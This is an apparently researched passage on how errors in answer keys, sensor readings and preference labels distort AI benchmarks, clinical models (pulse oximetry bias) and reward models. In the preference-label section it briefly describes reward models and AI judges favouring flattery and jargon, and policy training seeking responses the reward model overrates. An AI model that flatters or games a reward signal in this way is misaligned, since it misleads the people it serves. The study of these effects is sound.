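Models change places more easily when their scores are close together, as DeepSeek-R1's jump on GSM8K illustrates. The seven models on HLE were much further apart, spread over 20 points, and the correction changed no lead by more than 3.7 points. Luck also helped keep their order the same, because Gemini 3 Pro was only 1.5 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 and the two happened to gain almost the same amount.

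The effect on rankings also depends on whether the errors affect some models more than others. Seven Spider questions require the answer to remove quotation marks but don't mention this. A system that doesn't guess the rule fails all seven, which lowers scores but barely changes the rankings. FrontierMath's errors may have a similar effect. Its problems have large or complicated answers that a model has less than a 1% chance of guessing, so a model's wrong answer would almost never match an incorrect answer key.

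HLE may also show the effect of errors that cluster in certain subjects. Zhai and colleagues repaired questions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science. Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by about 8 points on the unchanged questions, as inferred from the published scores, but GPT-5.2 led by 3.6 points on the repaired ones. GPT-5.2 may be stronger in those five fields, in which case an answer key with more errors there would have understated its ability more than Gemini 3 Pro's.

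Rankings are least reliable when some models make the same mistakes as the answer key. BIRD's annotators sometimes left out DISTINCT, a keyword that stops a query from counting the same item twice. On two such questions, CHESS included the keyword and was marked wrong, while SFT CodeS-15B omitted it and was marked right. Correcting the key reversed both results. SFT CodeS-15B may have learned this error from its training examples or made it independently, and Jin and Zhu did not test which. The same question applies to EVA-02's weak results on the mislabeled ImageNet photographs.

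FrontierMath could have had this problem too, because OpenAI funded it and has access to many of its solutions. A model that had learned wrong answers from those solutions would have lost points in the revision. Every model's score rose instead, so there is no sign that this happened, although a model's other gains could have hidden a few such losses.

### What older comparisons can still support

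A large lead on the original version of a benchmark is still good evidence that one model was better, if the answers are hard to guess and the models had no access to the answer key. HLE's results support this, since every lead of more than 4 points remained after the answers were corrected. The same margin would be far too small to be good evidence on BIRD, where even the difference between first and fourteenth place did not remain after correction.

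Conclusions about what models cannot do are much weaker. Epoch AI's article on FrontierMath estimated that about 20% of the problems were probably out of reach for the models of the time, after allowing 10% for errors. Those models had already solved 57% of the problems. Since 42% turned out to need correction or removal, many of the supposedly unreachable problems may have been flawed. For the same reason, scores can level off because models have run out of correctly marked questions rather than because progress has stopped.

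Trends remain useful if every score comes from the same version of the questions, answer key and judge. Gemini 3 Pro's HLE score is 40.4% on one version and 48.2% on another, so a chart that mixed them could show about 8 points of progress from a model that hadn't changed. Many published scores lack the detail needed to rule this out.

When nobody has released a corrected version of a benchmark, an audit can at least show how cautious to be about its scores. Epoch AI has begun to collect this information in a project called Benchmark Reviews, which Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* in October. If an audit gives only an error rate, readers still need to know which models benefited from the errors before they can trust a small lead.

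## Measuring the effect of a biased input, with pulse oximetry as the case

Measuring the effect of a biased input requires retraining the model on a better measurement of the same people. This takes more work than correcting a wrong answer key and rescoring saved responses, and most records contain only one measurement. Intensive care records are an exception, because staff often read a patient's pulse oximeter and draw arterial blood within minutes of each other. *Evaluating the Impact of Pulse Oximetry Bias in Machine Learning* (Martins, Matos and colleagues, 2024) uses 163,396 of these paired measurements to compare models trained on the oximeter readings with models trained on the blood test results.

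### How a pulse oximeter turns light into a percentage

The sensor shines red and infrared light through a fingertip. Hemoglobin that carries oxygen absorbs less red light and more infrared light than hemoglobin that doesn't. Each heartbeat pushes extra arterial blood into the finger, so slightly less light gets through. The device compares the size of this dip for the two colors:

R = (red dip / steady red level) / (infrared dip / steady infrared level)

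A higher R means less oxygen. Manufacturers can't calculate the exact saturation from R by physics alone, because light scatters in skin and tissue, so they calibrate the device on healthy volunteers. The volunteers breathe air with less and less oxygen while staff draw arterial blood, and the manufacturer fits a curve that links each R to the blood result. A common textbook version of the curve is

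saturation = 110 − 25 × R

An R of 0.60 gives 95%, and an R of 0.76 gives 91%.

Dividing by the steady level doesn't completely cancel the effect of skin pigment, even though pigment absorbs the same share of light throughout the heartbeat. One proposed reason is that the red lamp emits a band of wavelengths, and melanin, the main skin pigment, absorbs the shorter ones more strongly, which changes the mix of light that reaches the blood. If this makes R 0.08 too low, the reading is 2 points too high. A curve fitted mostly to volunteers with light skin won't correct for this error.

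Skin pigment can also make readings less consistent. Patwari, Huang and Bonetta-Misteli (2022) explain in *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* that melanin absorbs more red light than infrared. This weakens the red signal relative to the noise.

The average error is small. *The accuracy of pulse oximetry in measuring oxygen saturation* pooled 14 studies by ethnicity and found that hospital oximeters read about 1.5 percentage points too high in people described as Black or African American (95% confidence interval about 1 to 2 points). The reviewers rated this evidence as low-certainty.

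### Low oxygen that the sensor misses

In a 2020 letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Sjoding and colleagues examined how a small average error affects individual patients. In two groups of seriously ill adults, they counted how often arterial blood showed a saturation below 88% when the oximeter read between 92% and 96%. In both groups, this happened almost three times as often in Black patients as in White patients, according to *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements* (Wong, Charpignon and colleagues, 2021).

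Wong and colleagues then did a larger study with records from five US hospital databases. For each of 87,971 hospital stays, they took the first arterial blood test and the closest oximeter reading from the five minutes before it. They included only oximeter readings of 88% or higher. If the blood test showed less than 88%, they counted the patient as having hidden hypoxemia, or low oxygen that the oximeter missed.

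| Group | Hospital stays | Hidden hypoxemia | Deaths in hospital, with hidden hypoxemia | Deaths in hospital, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 1,919 | 4.9% | 21.3% | 15.7% |
| Black | 26,032 | 6.9% | 20.6% | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 2,397 | 6.0% | 24.1% | 19.5% |
| White | 57,623 | 4.9% | 26.1% | 15.0% |

Patients with hidden hypoxemia also had more organ dysfunction a day later. Their average SOFA score, which rates the failure of six organ systems on a scale from 0 to 24, was 7.2, compared with 6.3 for the others. Two of the five databases lacked these scores. The differences in death and organ dysfunction remained after adjustment for age, sex and the SOFA score at the time of the blood test. However, the differences in deaths among Asian and Hispanic patients could be due to chance.

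Black patients had hidden hypoxemia 1.4 times as often as White patients, a much smaller ratio than in 2020, partly because the range of readings was wider. For readings between 93% and 96%, the rates were 10.9% for Black patients and 6.5% for White patients, a ratio of 1.7. That is still well below the 2020 ratio of about three, so the size of the disparity seems to depend on the hospitals and patients studied.

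The studies also share data. Patwari and colleagues note that the larger of the two datasets in the 2020 letter was eICU, a public collection of intensive care records. It also supplied 44% of the hospital stays in Wong and colleagues' study, all of Patwari and colleagues' data and part of the data for the experiment with models. Agreement among the four studies is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had used separate data.

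Wong and colleagues didn't design their study to show whether undetected low oxygen causes deaths. Severe illness can make the sensor less accurate by reducing blood flow to the fingers, so the illness could explain both the missed hypoxemia and the death. Patients with hidden hypoxemia already had more lactate in their blood before the test, a sign that they were sicker. The table provides weak evidence for this explanation too. Hidden hypoxemia was associated with 11 more deaths per 100 White patients, but 6 more per 100 Black patients. We would expect this pattern if skin pigment causes many of the missed cases in Black patients, while poor circulation causes a larger share of those in White patients.

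### Training the same model on each measurement

Martins and colleagues asked what these errors do to a model that uses oxygen saturation as an input. Their pairs came from 34,252 intensive care patients in the US, with the two measurements taken at most five minutes apart. The experiment had four steps:

1. Take each pair with the patient's other data, including age, sex, other illnesses, vital signs, blood tests and organ failure scores.
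2. Train one model with the oximeter reading and another with the blood value. Keep everything else the same, including the division into training and test patients.
3. Repeat this for ten different divisions of the data, never putting the same patient in both parts.
4. Compare the two models on the whole test set, and then separately for patients whose oximeter read too high, too low or about right.

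Only the oxygen measurement changes, so it must account for any consistent difference between the models. The models predicted three outcomes: whether the patient would die in hospital, whether they would have any respiratory dysfunction on the SOFA scale over the next day, and whether their total SOFA score would rise by at least two points. Standard logistic regression and XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, gave similar results. The figures below are for XGBoost.

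The models that used the blood value generally did slightly better. The difference was clearest where the oximeter had read at least 3 points too high. In those cases, the model using the blood value predicted 63% of the deaths in hospital (its recall), and the model using the sensor value predicted 59%.

Accuracy in the same group went up. The sensor model received reassuring oxygen readings, so it predicted fewer deaths, and because most patients survive, more of its predictions were correct. Anyone who checked only accuracy would conclude that the sensor's error had improved the model.

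Where the oximeter read too low, the sensor model had higher recall but lower accuracy than the other model. The models' scores for ranking patients by risk often differed only marginally. So the sensor's errors had little effect on overall performance but shifted the missed deaths toward patients whose oxygen it overestimated. A hospital couldn't identify those patients from the sensor alone, because only a blood test can show that the reading is wrong.

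Race didn't identify them well either. Hidden hypoxemia was more common among Black patients (3.8%) than White patients (2.8%), but the sensor model's results for Black patients as a group were not significantly worse. Its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, did fall significantly for Asian patients, from 0.55 to 0.51. But there were only 605 Asian patients, and the researchers compared so many groups, tasks and measures that some differences would probably look significant by chance.

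Two features of the design may make the sensor's effect look smaller than it is. Each model learned from the same kind of measurement it later received, so training could compensate for an offset shared by all patients, as in the earlier dosing example. The models also received a respiratory SOFA score, which doctors normally calculate from the oxygen in arterial blood, so the sensor model may have had some indirect information from earlier blood tests.

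The experiment also doesn't show what happens when a hospital buys better sensors but keeps its old model. To find out, researchers would have to train the model on oximeter readings and then test it on blood values, which they could do with the same pairs.

### Who gets a blood test

Paired measurements exist only for patients whose doctors ordered an arterial blood test, and these are mostly sicker patients. This skew exists even within intensive care. About 17.6% of the patients in the data died in hospital, but 24.0% of the pairs came from them, because staff drew their blood more often.

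Race also affects who is in the data. In the hospitals Wong and colleagues studied, White patients had an arterial blood test in 5.6% of their hospital encounters, Asian patients in 3.4%, Black patients in 2.8% and Hispanic patients in 1.9%. White patients were more likely to have the test even when compared with patients who had similar organ failure scores. If doctors tested only the sickest Black patients, the Black and White patients in the data aren't fully comparable. Wong and colleagues think hospitals probably missed some hidden hypoxemia in the groups they tested less.

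The results may not apply to people on ordinary wards or at home. Their circulation is usually better, which should make the oximeter more accurate, but they are less likely to have a blood test that would reveal a wrong reading. Researchers could test this by drawing blood from a random sample of these patients, though the procedure is painful and few of them would need it for their own care.

The same method works for other devices if some patients have both measurements. *A Data-Driven Framework for the Assessment and Mitigation of Clinical Measurement Disparities* (Martins, 2024) applied it to forehead thermometers, which also rely on infrared light. An initial comparison of fever readings in Black and White patients found differences in opposite directions, but they were not statistically significant.

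### From the sensor to a sleep apnea diagnosis

People with sleep apnea repeatedly stop breathing, or breathe too shallowly, while they sleep. Doctors judge its severity by the number of these events per hour. Medicare, the US health program for older people, counts a shallow-breathing event, or hypopnea, only if airflow falls by 30% and oxygen saturation by at least 4%, according to *Sex, but Not Race, Influences OSA Diagnosis*. A second common rule accepts a 3% fall in oxygen, or a brief awakening visible in the brain waves, instead of the 4% fall. Sleep clinics measure the fall in oxygen with a pulse oximeter.

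In November 2026, Azarbarzin and colleagues published a study of this scoring in the *American Journal of Respiratory and Critical Care Medicine*. Using two existing studies, the Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis (MESA) and the Sleep Heart Health Study, they identified breathing events from airflow alone and then checked how many met the 4% rule. The share that did was 21% lower in Black participants than in White participants in MESA and 20% lower in the Sleep Heart Health Study, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026).

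A constant offset wouldn't have this effect. If an oximeter reads 3 points too high both before and during an event, the measured fall is still correct. The offset has to grow as oxygen falls. Patwari and colleagues found a similar pattern in intensive care. The average error was 0.93 points higher for Black patients than for White patients when the oximeter read 97% or more, but about 1.7 points higher for readings between 87% and 96%. If sleepers' readings behave the same way, a fall from the upper range to the lower one will look about 0.8 points too small. A true fall of 4.5 points would then be measured as 3.7 and not counted.

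A 20% undercount can change a diagnosis. Doctors usually call sleep apnea moderate from 15 events per hour. Someone who has 18 qualifying hypopneas per hour would score about 14 and be diagnosed with mild apnea. The effect is smaller for people who often stop breathing completely, because those events count whether or not oxygen falls.

Sleep studies don't include arterial blood tests, so Azarbarzin and colleagues had no reference method and instead compared the oxygen-based score with one based on the heart's response to each event, which doesn't use the oximeter's oxygen reading. The heart-rate score showed no comparable racial difference. Among Black participants in both studies, it was also associated with later cardiovascular events or death, while the oxygen-based scores had no significant association with these outcomes.

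This makes the sensor a plausible cause, but other explanations remain. A person's oxygen can fall less during an event because the event is shorter or because their lungs hold more air. Also, one score can be significantly associated with death while another is not, even when the two associations differ only slightly.

*Sex, but Not Race, Influences OSA Diagnosis*, published in December 2025, compared diagnoses under the 4% and 3% rules and found no influence of race. Since the 3% rule also accepts awakenings, we might expect it to recover more missed events in Black patients, so this result counts somewhat against a large sensor effect. But both rules still depend heavily on the oximeter, so comparing them could miss an error that affects both.

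### Why hospitals can't recalculate old readings

A hospital would need the value of R to recalculate an old reading with a better calibration curve, but the oximeter usually sends only the final percentage to the patient's record.

The databases that Wong and colleagues used also don't include the oximeter's brand or signal quality. Patwari and colleagues found no record of skin color in eICU. Many of eICU's bedside readings are medians over five minutes, which can hide a brief drop in oxygen.

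Researchers can still estimate how likely a reading is to be badly wrong. In Wong and colleagues' data, a Black patient with a reading between 93% and 96% had a 10.9% chance of a true value below 88%. To test whether an old finding depends on such errors, researchers could use paired data to draw plausible true values for every patient, repeat the analysis many times and see how often the conclusion changes. The estimates will probably be too pessimistic for patients who were not sick enough to need a blood test.

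Errors in oximeter readings affect more than individual care. *Towards Enhancing Data Equity in Public Health Data Science* (2025) warns that they also enter population health datasets, where they can distort research and public health decisions.

### Predicting the true value from the reading and race

One shortcut is to subtract the average error for the patient's racial group. In Patwari and colleagues' data, the oximeter read 2.6 points too high on average for Black patients and 1.6 points too high for White patients, so the correction would be one point larger for Black patients. Patwari and colleagues used about 218,000 pairs of readings, taken at most ten minutes apart, to test whether different thresholds could make the oximeter equally good at detecting a true saturation below 88% in both groups.

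| Group | Raise an alarm below | Low-oxygen cases detected | False alarms among other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patients | 88.5% | 30% | 2.5% |
| Black patients | 88.5% | 22% | 2.8% |
| Black patients | 90.5% | 29.4% | 4.0% |

With the higher threshold, the oximeter detected nearly the same share of low-oxygen cases in Black patients as in White patients, but it raised 60% more false alarms. No pair of thresholds made both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate equal across the two groups. The errors for Black patients are both higher on average and more spread out, and subtracting a constant doesn't reduce the spread. Errors of more than 10 points occurred in 8.1% of paired readings from Black patients and 4.9% of those from White patients. For Asian patients, a one-point shift brought the results close to those for White patients, although there was far less data.

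Some of the extra spread may come from using race in place of skin color. Suppose half of a group's patients have lighter skin and an offset of 1 point, and the other half have darker skin and an offset of 4. Correcting by the average, 2.5 points, leaves readings 1.5 points too low in the first half and 1.5 points too high in the second. As Patwari and colleagues point out, Americans classified as Black have a wide range of skin tones, partly because US laws once counted anyone with any Black ancestry as Black. Hospital records also allow only one entry for race, even if a patient belongs to more than one group.

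A model can use more information than a fixed correction. In 2024, Karli and Unluturk, in *Addressing Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry*, trained a model to predict the blood value from the oximeter reading, race, age, sex, weight, height and the time between the two measurements. The average squared error fell from 30.76 for the raw reading to 4.72, so the typical error fell from about 5.5 points to 2.2. Among patients in the test data who needed treatment, the raw reading missed 219 of 363 Black patients and 159 of 360 White patients. The model missed none of the Black patients and 49 of the White patients.

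These results are probably too optimistic. Karli and Unluturk balanced the data so that about half of the patients had a blood value between 85% and 90%. Such values are much rarer in ordinary care, so a model trained on the balanced data would raise many false alarms there. Balancing also makes the raw oximeter look worse by giving more weight to cases that the sensor tends to overestimate.

The balanced data may also contain duplicates. The source dataset has 49,099 pairs, of which roughly 4,900 are from Black patients if their share is about a tenth, as in the version Martins and colleagues used. If the test set was a fifth of the balanced data, a common choice, the full set would need about 1,800 Black patients with low blood oxygen, or more than a third of all the Black patients available. That seems too many to reach without copying records. The paper doesn't explain how the data were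 balanced. If copies of one patient's record ended up in both the training and test data, the model could identify the patient by weight, height and age, which were among its most influential inputs.

The paper also doesn't compare models with and without race, so it can't show how much including race helped. Martins's thesis tested three ways of reducing the bias, using an extended version of the same dataset, and found them "not globally advantageous", although they reduced some disparities.

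Race can capture the average difference between groups measured with a particular mix of devices, which can be useful in statistics about those groups. Zink and colleagues' race term, for example, improved cancer predictions when family history was unreliable. But race can't substitute for information about one person's skin tone, circulation or oximeter. And if a hospital replaced a biased oximeter with an accurate one, a race correction would keep lowering readings that were already right. Azarbarzin likewise doesn't recommend separate thresholds by race for sleep apnea and wants more accurate measurements instead.

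### New rules and new devices

Regulators judge an oximeter by its root-mean-square error, which combines the offset and the random error:

root-mean-square error = √(average of (oximeter reading − blood value)²)

A 2013 FDA guidance document set the limit at 3 points, and a 2017 standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) set it at 4. The FDA's rules also called for at least 15% of the test group to have diverse skin pigmentation, including two people with dark skin, according to Wong and colleagues.

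An oximeter can pass such a test despite a large bias. Suppose its random error has a standard deviation of 2 points, and it also reads 3 points too high for the 15% of volunteers with dark skin. The error for the whole group is

√(2² + 0.15 × 3²) = 2.3

This is within both limits. For the volunteers with dark skin alone, the error is √(2² + 3²) = 3.6 points, which exceeds the FDA's limit.

*Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* (2025) tested 34 oximeters on healthy adults while lowering their oxygen in steps. The researchers rated skin tone by eye and also measured it with an instrument. They applied both the existing rules and the revisions they expected from the ISO and the FDA, using groups of 24 volunteers, at least a quarter of whom had dark skin.

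| Rule | Oximeters that passed, out of 34 |
|---|---|
| ISO, 2017 | 28 |
| FDA, 2013 | 22 |
| ISO, expected revision | 21 |
| FDA, expected revision | 1 |

Only 11 of the 34 devices had a more positive bias in people with dark skin, so any correction based on race or skin tone alone would be wrong for many devices. The average bias in a hospital's data therefore also depends partly on which oximeters the hospital bought.

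For 18 devices, the result could change from pass to fail depending on which volunteers were in the group. Suppose each person has an offset, and the standard deviation across people is 1.5 points. With six volunteers with dark skin and 18 with lighter skin, the measured difference between the groups will typically vary by 1.5 × √(1/6 + 1/18), or about 0.7 points, even if the device has no bias. With 150 volunteers in the same proportions, it will vary by less than 0.3 points.

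In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA asks for at least 150 participants and gives more specific instructions on including a range of skin tones, according to MedTech Dive. FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) labels the draft non-binding and "not for implementation". The agency still hadn't finalized it by October 2026, when it put the task on its second-tier list for fiscal 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The FDA publishes documents on that list only if it has the resources. The ISO was also still revising its standard when the test of 34 oximeters appeared in October 2025.

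Manufacturers are already updating their oximeters ahead of the final rules. The FDA has cleared a new Philips clip sensor, which the company says has a root-mean-square error of 1.6 points and differs by less than half a point between people with light and dark skin. Philips based its error figure on controlled tests that lowered volunteers' oxygen. A study of paired readings from hospital patients would show whether the sensor is equally accurate in seriously ill people. Medtronic has also received clearance for an updated oximeter, which it says exceeds the requirements in the FDA's guidance across all skin tones.

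## When flawed labels are the training signal

Developers train chatbots partly on preference pairs, in which a person or a model has compared two responses to the same prompt and marked one as better. The chatbot learns from these labels what a good response looks like, so errors in them can change how it behaves. The labels are harder to check than an oximeter reading, because preferences have no reference method like the arterial blood test.

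### How preference pairs train a model

Many developers first use the pairs to train a reward model, which gives each response a score. The Bradley–Terry formula, published in 1952, converts two scores into a probability:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2.2 gives 90%. The curve is the same as in the Rasch model, with the other response's score in place of the question's difficulty. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce a penalty for each pair:

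penalty = −log(probability of the recorded choice)

The penalty is 0.11 if the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 90%, and 2.3 if it gives 10%. A flipped label on a clear-cut pair therefore pushes the model strongly toward the wrong choice.

The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Because training searches for high scores, it tends to find responses that the reward model overrates, much as a search for the best material tends to find incorrect records.

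Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, describe it as a favored technique because it is simple and efficient. It uses the same formula, but takes each score from the language model itself:

score of a response = β × log(its probability under the model in training / its probability under the starting model)

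Here β is a constant that the developers set. Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, so a wrong label directly trains the model to favor the worse response.

### Random flips and systematic flips

Suppose people prefer response A to response B with probability p, and random slips flip a share e of the labels. The recorded probability, meaning the share of labels that favor A, follows the same formula as a score under a flawed answer key with two options:

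recorded probability = p(1 − 2e) + e

If the true probability of preferring A is 90% (p = 0.90) and 10% of labels are flipped (e = 0.1), the labels favor A 82% of the time. The reward model still ranks A first, but it learns a reward lead of 1.5 instead of 2.2. The lead shrinks most when the preference is clear, falling from 4.6 to 2.1 for a 99% preference but only from 0.41 to 0.32 for a 60% preference. Developers also need about 1.6 times as many pairs for the model to learn as reliably as it would from correct labels.

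Systematic flips can reverse the ranking. Suppose the flips affect only one type of pair, such as those where the better response is short. This type makes up 10% of the data, and 80% of its labels are flipped. Only 8% of all labels are now wrong, fewer than in the random example. But within this type, a preference of 0.90 becomes

0.90 × (1 − 1.6) + 0.8 = 0.26

The reward model learns that the worse response wins 74% of the time.

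Flipping every label turns p into 1 − p. *TIS-DPO* (2024) includes a test of this on the UltraFeedback dataset. A Llama model trained on reversed pairs scored 2.5 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a chat test, and won only 3.1% of direct comparisons. The same model scored 6.6 on MT-Bench after normal training.

### UltraFeedback, Zephyr and Notus

UltraFeedback contains about 64,000 prompts, each with four responses from different language models. Its creators used GPT-4, then a leading model, to rate each response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. Separately, GPT-4 wrote a critique of each response and gave it an overall score from 1 to 10. The original paper, *UltraFeedback* (2023), compares reward models trained on each kind of score. But a fault in the data had turned some of the lowest overall scores into 10, the highest.

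A team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, then made a "binarized" version with one pair of responses per prompt. According to *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), the team chose the response with the highest score and drew the rejected one at random from the other three. If the correct scores for a prompt are 7, 6, 5 and 1, the response that scored 7 should be chosen. If the 1 was recorded as a 10, the worst response is chosen instead, and the pair is wrong whichever of the other three is rejected.

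Picking the highest-scoring response also raises the error rate. Each prompt has four responses, so if 1% of responses were wrongly scored 10, up to 4% of the pairs would be wrong.

The Hugging Face team used the binarized data to train Zephyr, a chatbot described in *Zephyr* (2023). Soon afterward, Argilla, a company that makes data-labeling software, sorted the chosen responses by score, read some of those at the top, and found that several were bad. Its staff also compared the scores with GPT-4's critiques and found that some responses with scores of 10 had very negative critiques.

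A simple automatic check could have found the same problem by flagging responses with an overall score of 10 but low ratings for all four qualities, since the dataset contained both kinds of score.

Argilla first identified hundreds of faulty examples and later narrowed its list to about 2,000. It didn't report how many pairs were wrong. If each example came from a different prompt, the fault affected about 3% of the dataset.

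Argilla rebuilt the pairs using the average of the four ratings instead of waiting for a corrected dataset. In December 2023 it released Notus, a model with the same starting point and training recipe as Zephyr. Argilla's *Model Card for Notus 7B v1* lists the preference data as the only difference between the two models.

| Test | Zephyr | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (share of comparisons won) | 90.60% | 91.42% |
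| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.34 | 7.30 |
| Average of seven academic tests | 52.15 | 52.89 |
| TruthfulQA, one of the seven | 57.45 | 54.37 |
| Average of the other six | 51.27 | 52.65 |

The differences are small. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so Notus's advantage there amounts to about seven responses.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the fault. The chosen response changed in about half of the pairs, far more than the roughly 3% that the fault might explain. Most of the changes came from using a different score. Isolating the fault's effect would require training a third model on the overall scores with only the false 10s corrected. Argilla said it wanted to find out which score works better once the data was fixed.

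Researchers at AllenAI pointed out another problem with the new pairs. UltraFeedback includes prompts from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, so both Zephyr and Notus had trained on questions from one of their own tests. Argilla warned that both models' TruthfulQA scores were probably inaccurate and promised to remove the prompts from future training data. Without that test, Notus's lead on the academic average grows from 0.7 to 1.4 points. In the conference talk *From GPU-poor to data-rich*, Argilla employee Berenstein (2024) acknowledged that the company had fixed one fault and overlooked the other.

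The overlap may not have raised the scores much. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports that a model's truthfulness score fell slightly, from 56.6 to 55.7, after training on only UltraFeedback's 811 TruthfulQA prompts. Training on 60,908 UltraFeedback examples raised the score to 69.3. But 811 examples may be too few to change a model much, and the prompts could have more effect in a longer training run.

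Researchers still use UltraFeedback in several forms. *E-Scores for (In)Correctness Assessment of Generative Model Outputs* (2025) uses the four ratings and deliberately includes the TruthfulQA prompts as test material. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a method for building new preference data, also rates separate qualities from 1 to 5. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (July 2026) uses a prompt for an overall score from 1 to 10. *Ultra-DPO* (November 2026) trains on "64K preference pairs" from UltraFeedback. The number of pairs doesn't identify the version, because Zephyr's pairs and Argilla's come from the same prompts. Anyone comparing two results on UltraFeedback needs to know which score determined the chosen responses and whether the TruthfulQA prompts were removed.

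### Small preferences that become strong ones

Labels can also teach a model the wrong rule even when each label is defensible. If people choose responses with technical jargon slightly more often than those without, a reward model may learn to favor jargon itself.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five such features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They used a language model to write two versions of a response that differed mainly in one feature. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the choices of four reward models.

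The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average, and in more than half for jargon and vagueness. They preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people mostly did too, so disagreement was lowest for that feature. General-purpose models acting as judges were also biased. They chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

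The researchers looked for the source of these biases in 2,500 pairs from the data that had trained all four reward models. When only one response in a pair used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time, compared with 65.5% when only one used a list.

Such a small preference could grow once a reward model learns it. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a model that learned exactly the 54.4% tendency would score the version with jargon about 0.18 higher, if the two versions were otherwise equal. That gap still corresponds to a 54.4% probability, but anyone who picks the version with the higher score would pick the one with jargon every time. A language model in training would also receive slightly more reward whenever it added jargon.

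Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the biases by adding training pairs. Each pair ranked the original chosen response above a rejected response that they had rewritten to contain more of the unwanted feature. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell most for vagueness and jargon, but it rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery and from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists. The reward models had already favored flattery less than people did, and the new pairs made them favor it even less.

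Comparing several reward models may not reveal this kind of bias, because many of them have similar origins. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, looked at the 20 best models on RewardBench, a popular test for reward models. Sixteen of them used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or had trained on very similar data.

### Mislabels in the tests for reward models

Tests for reward models also consist of preference pairs, and the labels on those pairs can be wrong too. In May 2026, Land and Bikel published an audit of seven benchmarks. Four test preferences, and three consist of factual multiple-choice questions. They collected answers to 20,986 items from 114 models, including six reward models.

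Their method extends the item response theory used to search GSM8K for errors. It adds a floor and a ceiling to the curve for each item:

probability of matching the key = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

The floor c is how often very weak models match the answer key, the ceiling d is how often very strong ones do, and a controls how steep the curve is. For a sound item, d should be close to 1. Land and Bikel fit the curve to each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0. If the second curve fits better, stronger models are less likely to agree with the key, and they flag the item for review.

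The list contained 874 items. GPT-5.4, which read arguments for and against each label, judged 81% of these items to be mislabeled or subjective, compared with 3% of the other items. Of the 200 most suspicious items, excluding subjective ones, 95% were mislabeled. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models on the panel, but removing its answers hardly changed the ranking of suspicious items. It could still share mistakes with the other models, and people checked only the items near the top of the list.

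By the published counts, the method flagged 6.6% of the preference items it could analyze and 0.5% of the factual ones. The highest rate was 32%, in the hardest chat section of RM-Bench. Rejected responses in RM-Bench are good responses with factual errors inserted, and the style also varies. Some pairs therefore match a very short correct response with a detailed one that has a small flaw, and a reader could reasonably prefer the second.

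The low rate for factual questions may understate the errors in their keys. The method flagged only five GSM8K questions, far fewer than the earlier review had found. In the multiple-choice version, the true answer may be missing from the options, which would lead strong models to choose the answer in the key.

Land and Bikel reviewed flagged items by hand and found three main causes of errors. The most common was a mechanical rule, such as marking a response as better because it met a formatting requirement. Other errors came unchanged from source datasets, including GSM8K and an advanced version of MMLU, and sometimes spread to many variants of the same item. The remaining items had no single best answer. In one question from MATH, a matrix has a determinant of −1, and the task is to find the determinant of seven times that matrix. The key's answer, −49, is correct only for a 2 × 2 matrix,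 and the question doesn't give the size.

The method can flag a correct label as a mistake when strong models all choose the same plausible wrong option. This may explain six flagged questions from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. The method also needs many models. When it used all 114, 98% of the 100 most suspicious items were mislabeled, compared with 90% for panels of 29 and 71% for panels of seven.

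The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the detected mislabels on the preference benchmarks, while its peers agreed with 38%. Like Model B in the earlier example, it gained points there by making the same mistakes as the answer key. Its agreement with mislabels on the factual benchmarks was not unusual.

Skywork selected 26 million training pairs from a pool of 40 million, collected from more than 40 public sources. Some of this data may overlap with the benchmarks. Skywork may also have used benchmark results to choose its data or model, which could favor a version that happened to match the benchmarks' errors. Land and Bikel couldn't test either explanation because Skywork has not released the training data.

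The effect on the model's overall score is probably modest. If 6.6% of items are flagged and the model has a 40-point advantage on them, it gains

0.066 × 40 ≈ 2.6 points

Land and Bikel measured the 78% on only the more suspicious of the flagged items, so the true gain is probably smaller. The gain could reach about 13 points on RM-Bench's hardest chat section, where nearly a third of the items are flagged. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports first place for the 8-billion-parameter model on seven benchmarks, including all four preference benchmarks in the audit. A close result on one of those four is worth rechecking, but the wrong labels probably don't explain large leads on all of them.

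### Training on corrected medical labels

The harm from wrong training labels is easier to measure when questions have correct answers. MedCalc-Bench tests whether models can calculate a medical score, such as the risk of bleeding, from a patient's notes. It has about 10,000 training cases and 1,047 test cases, covering 55 types of score.

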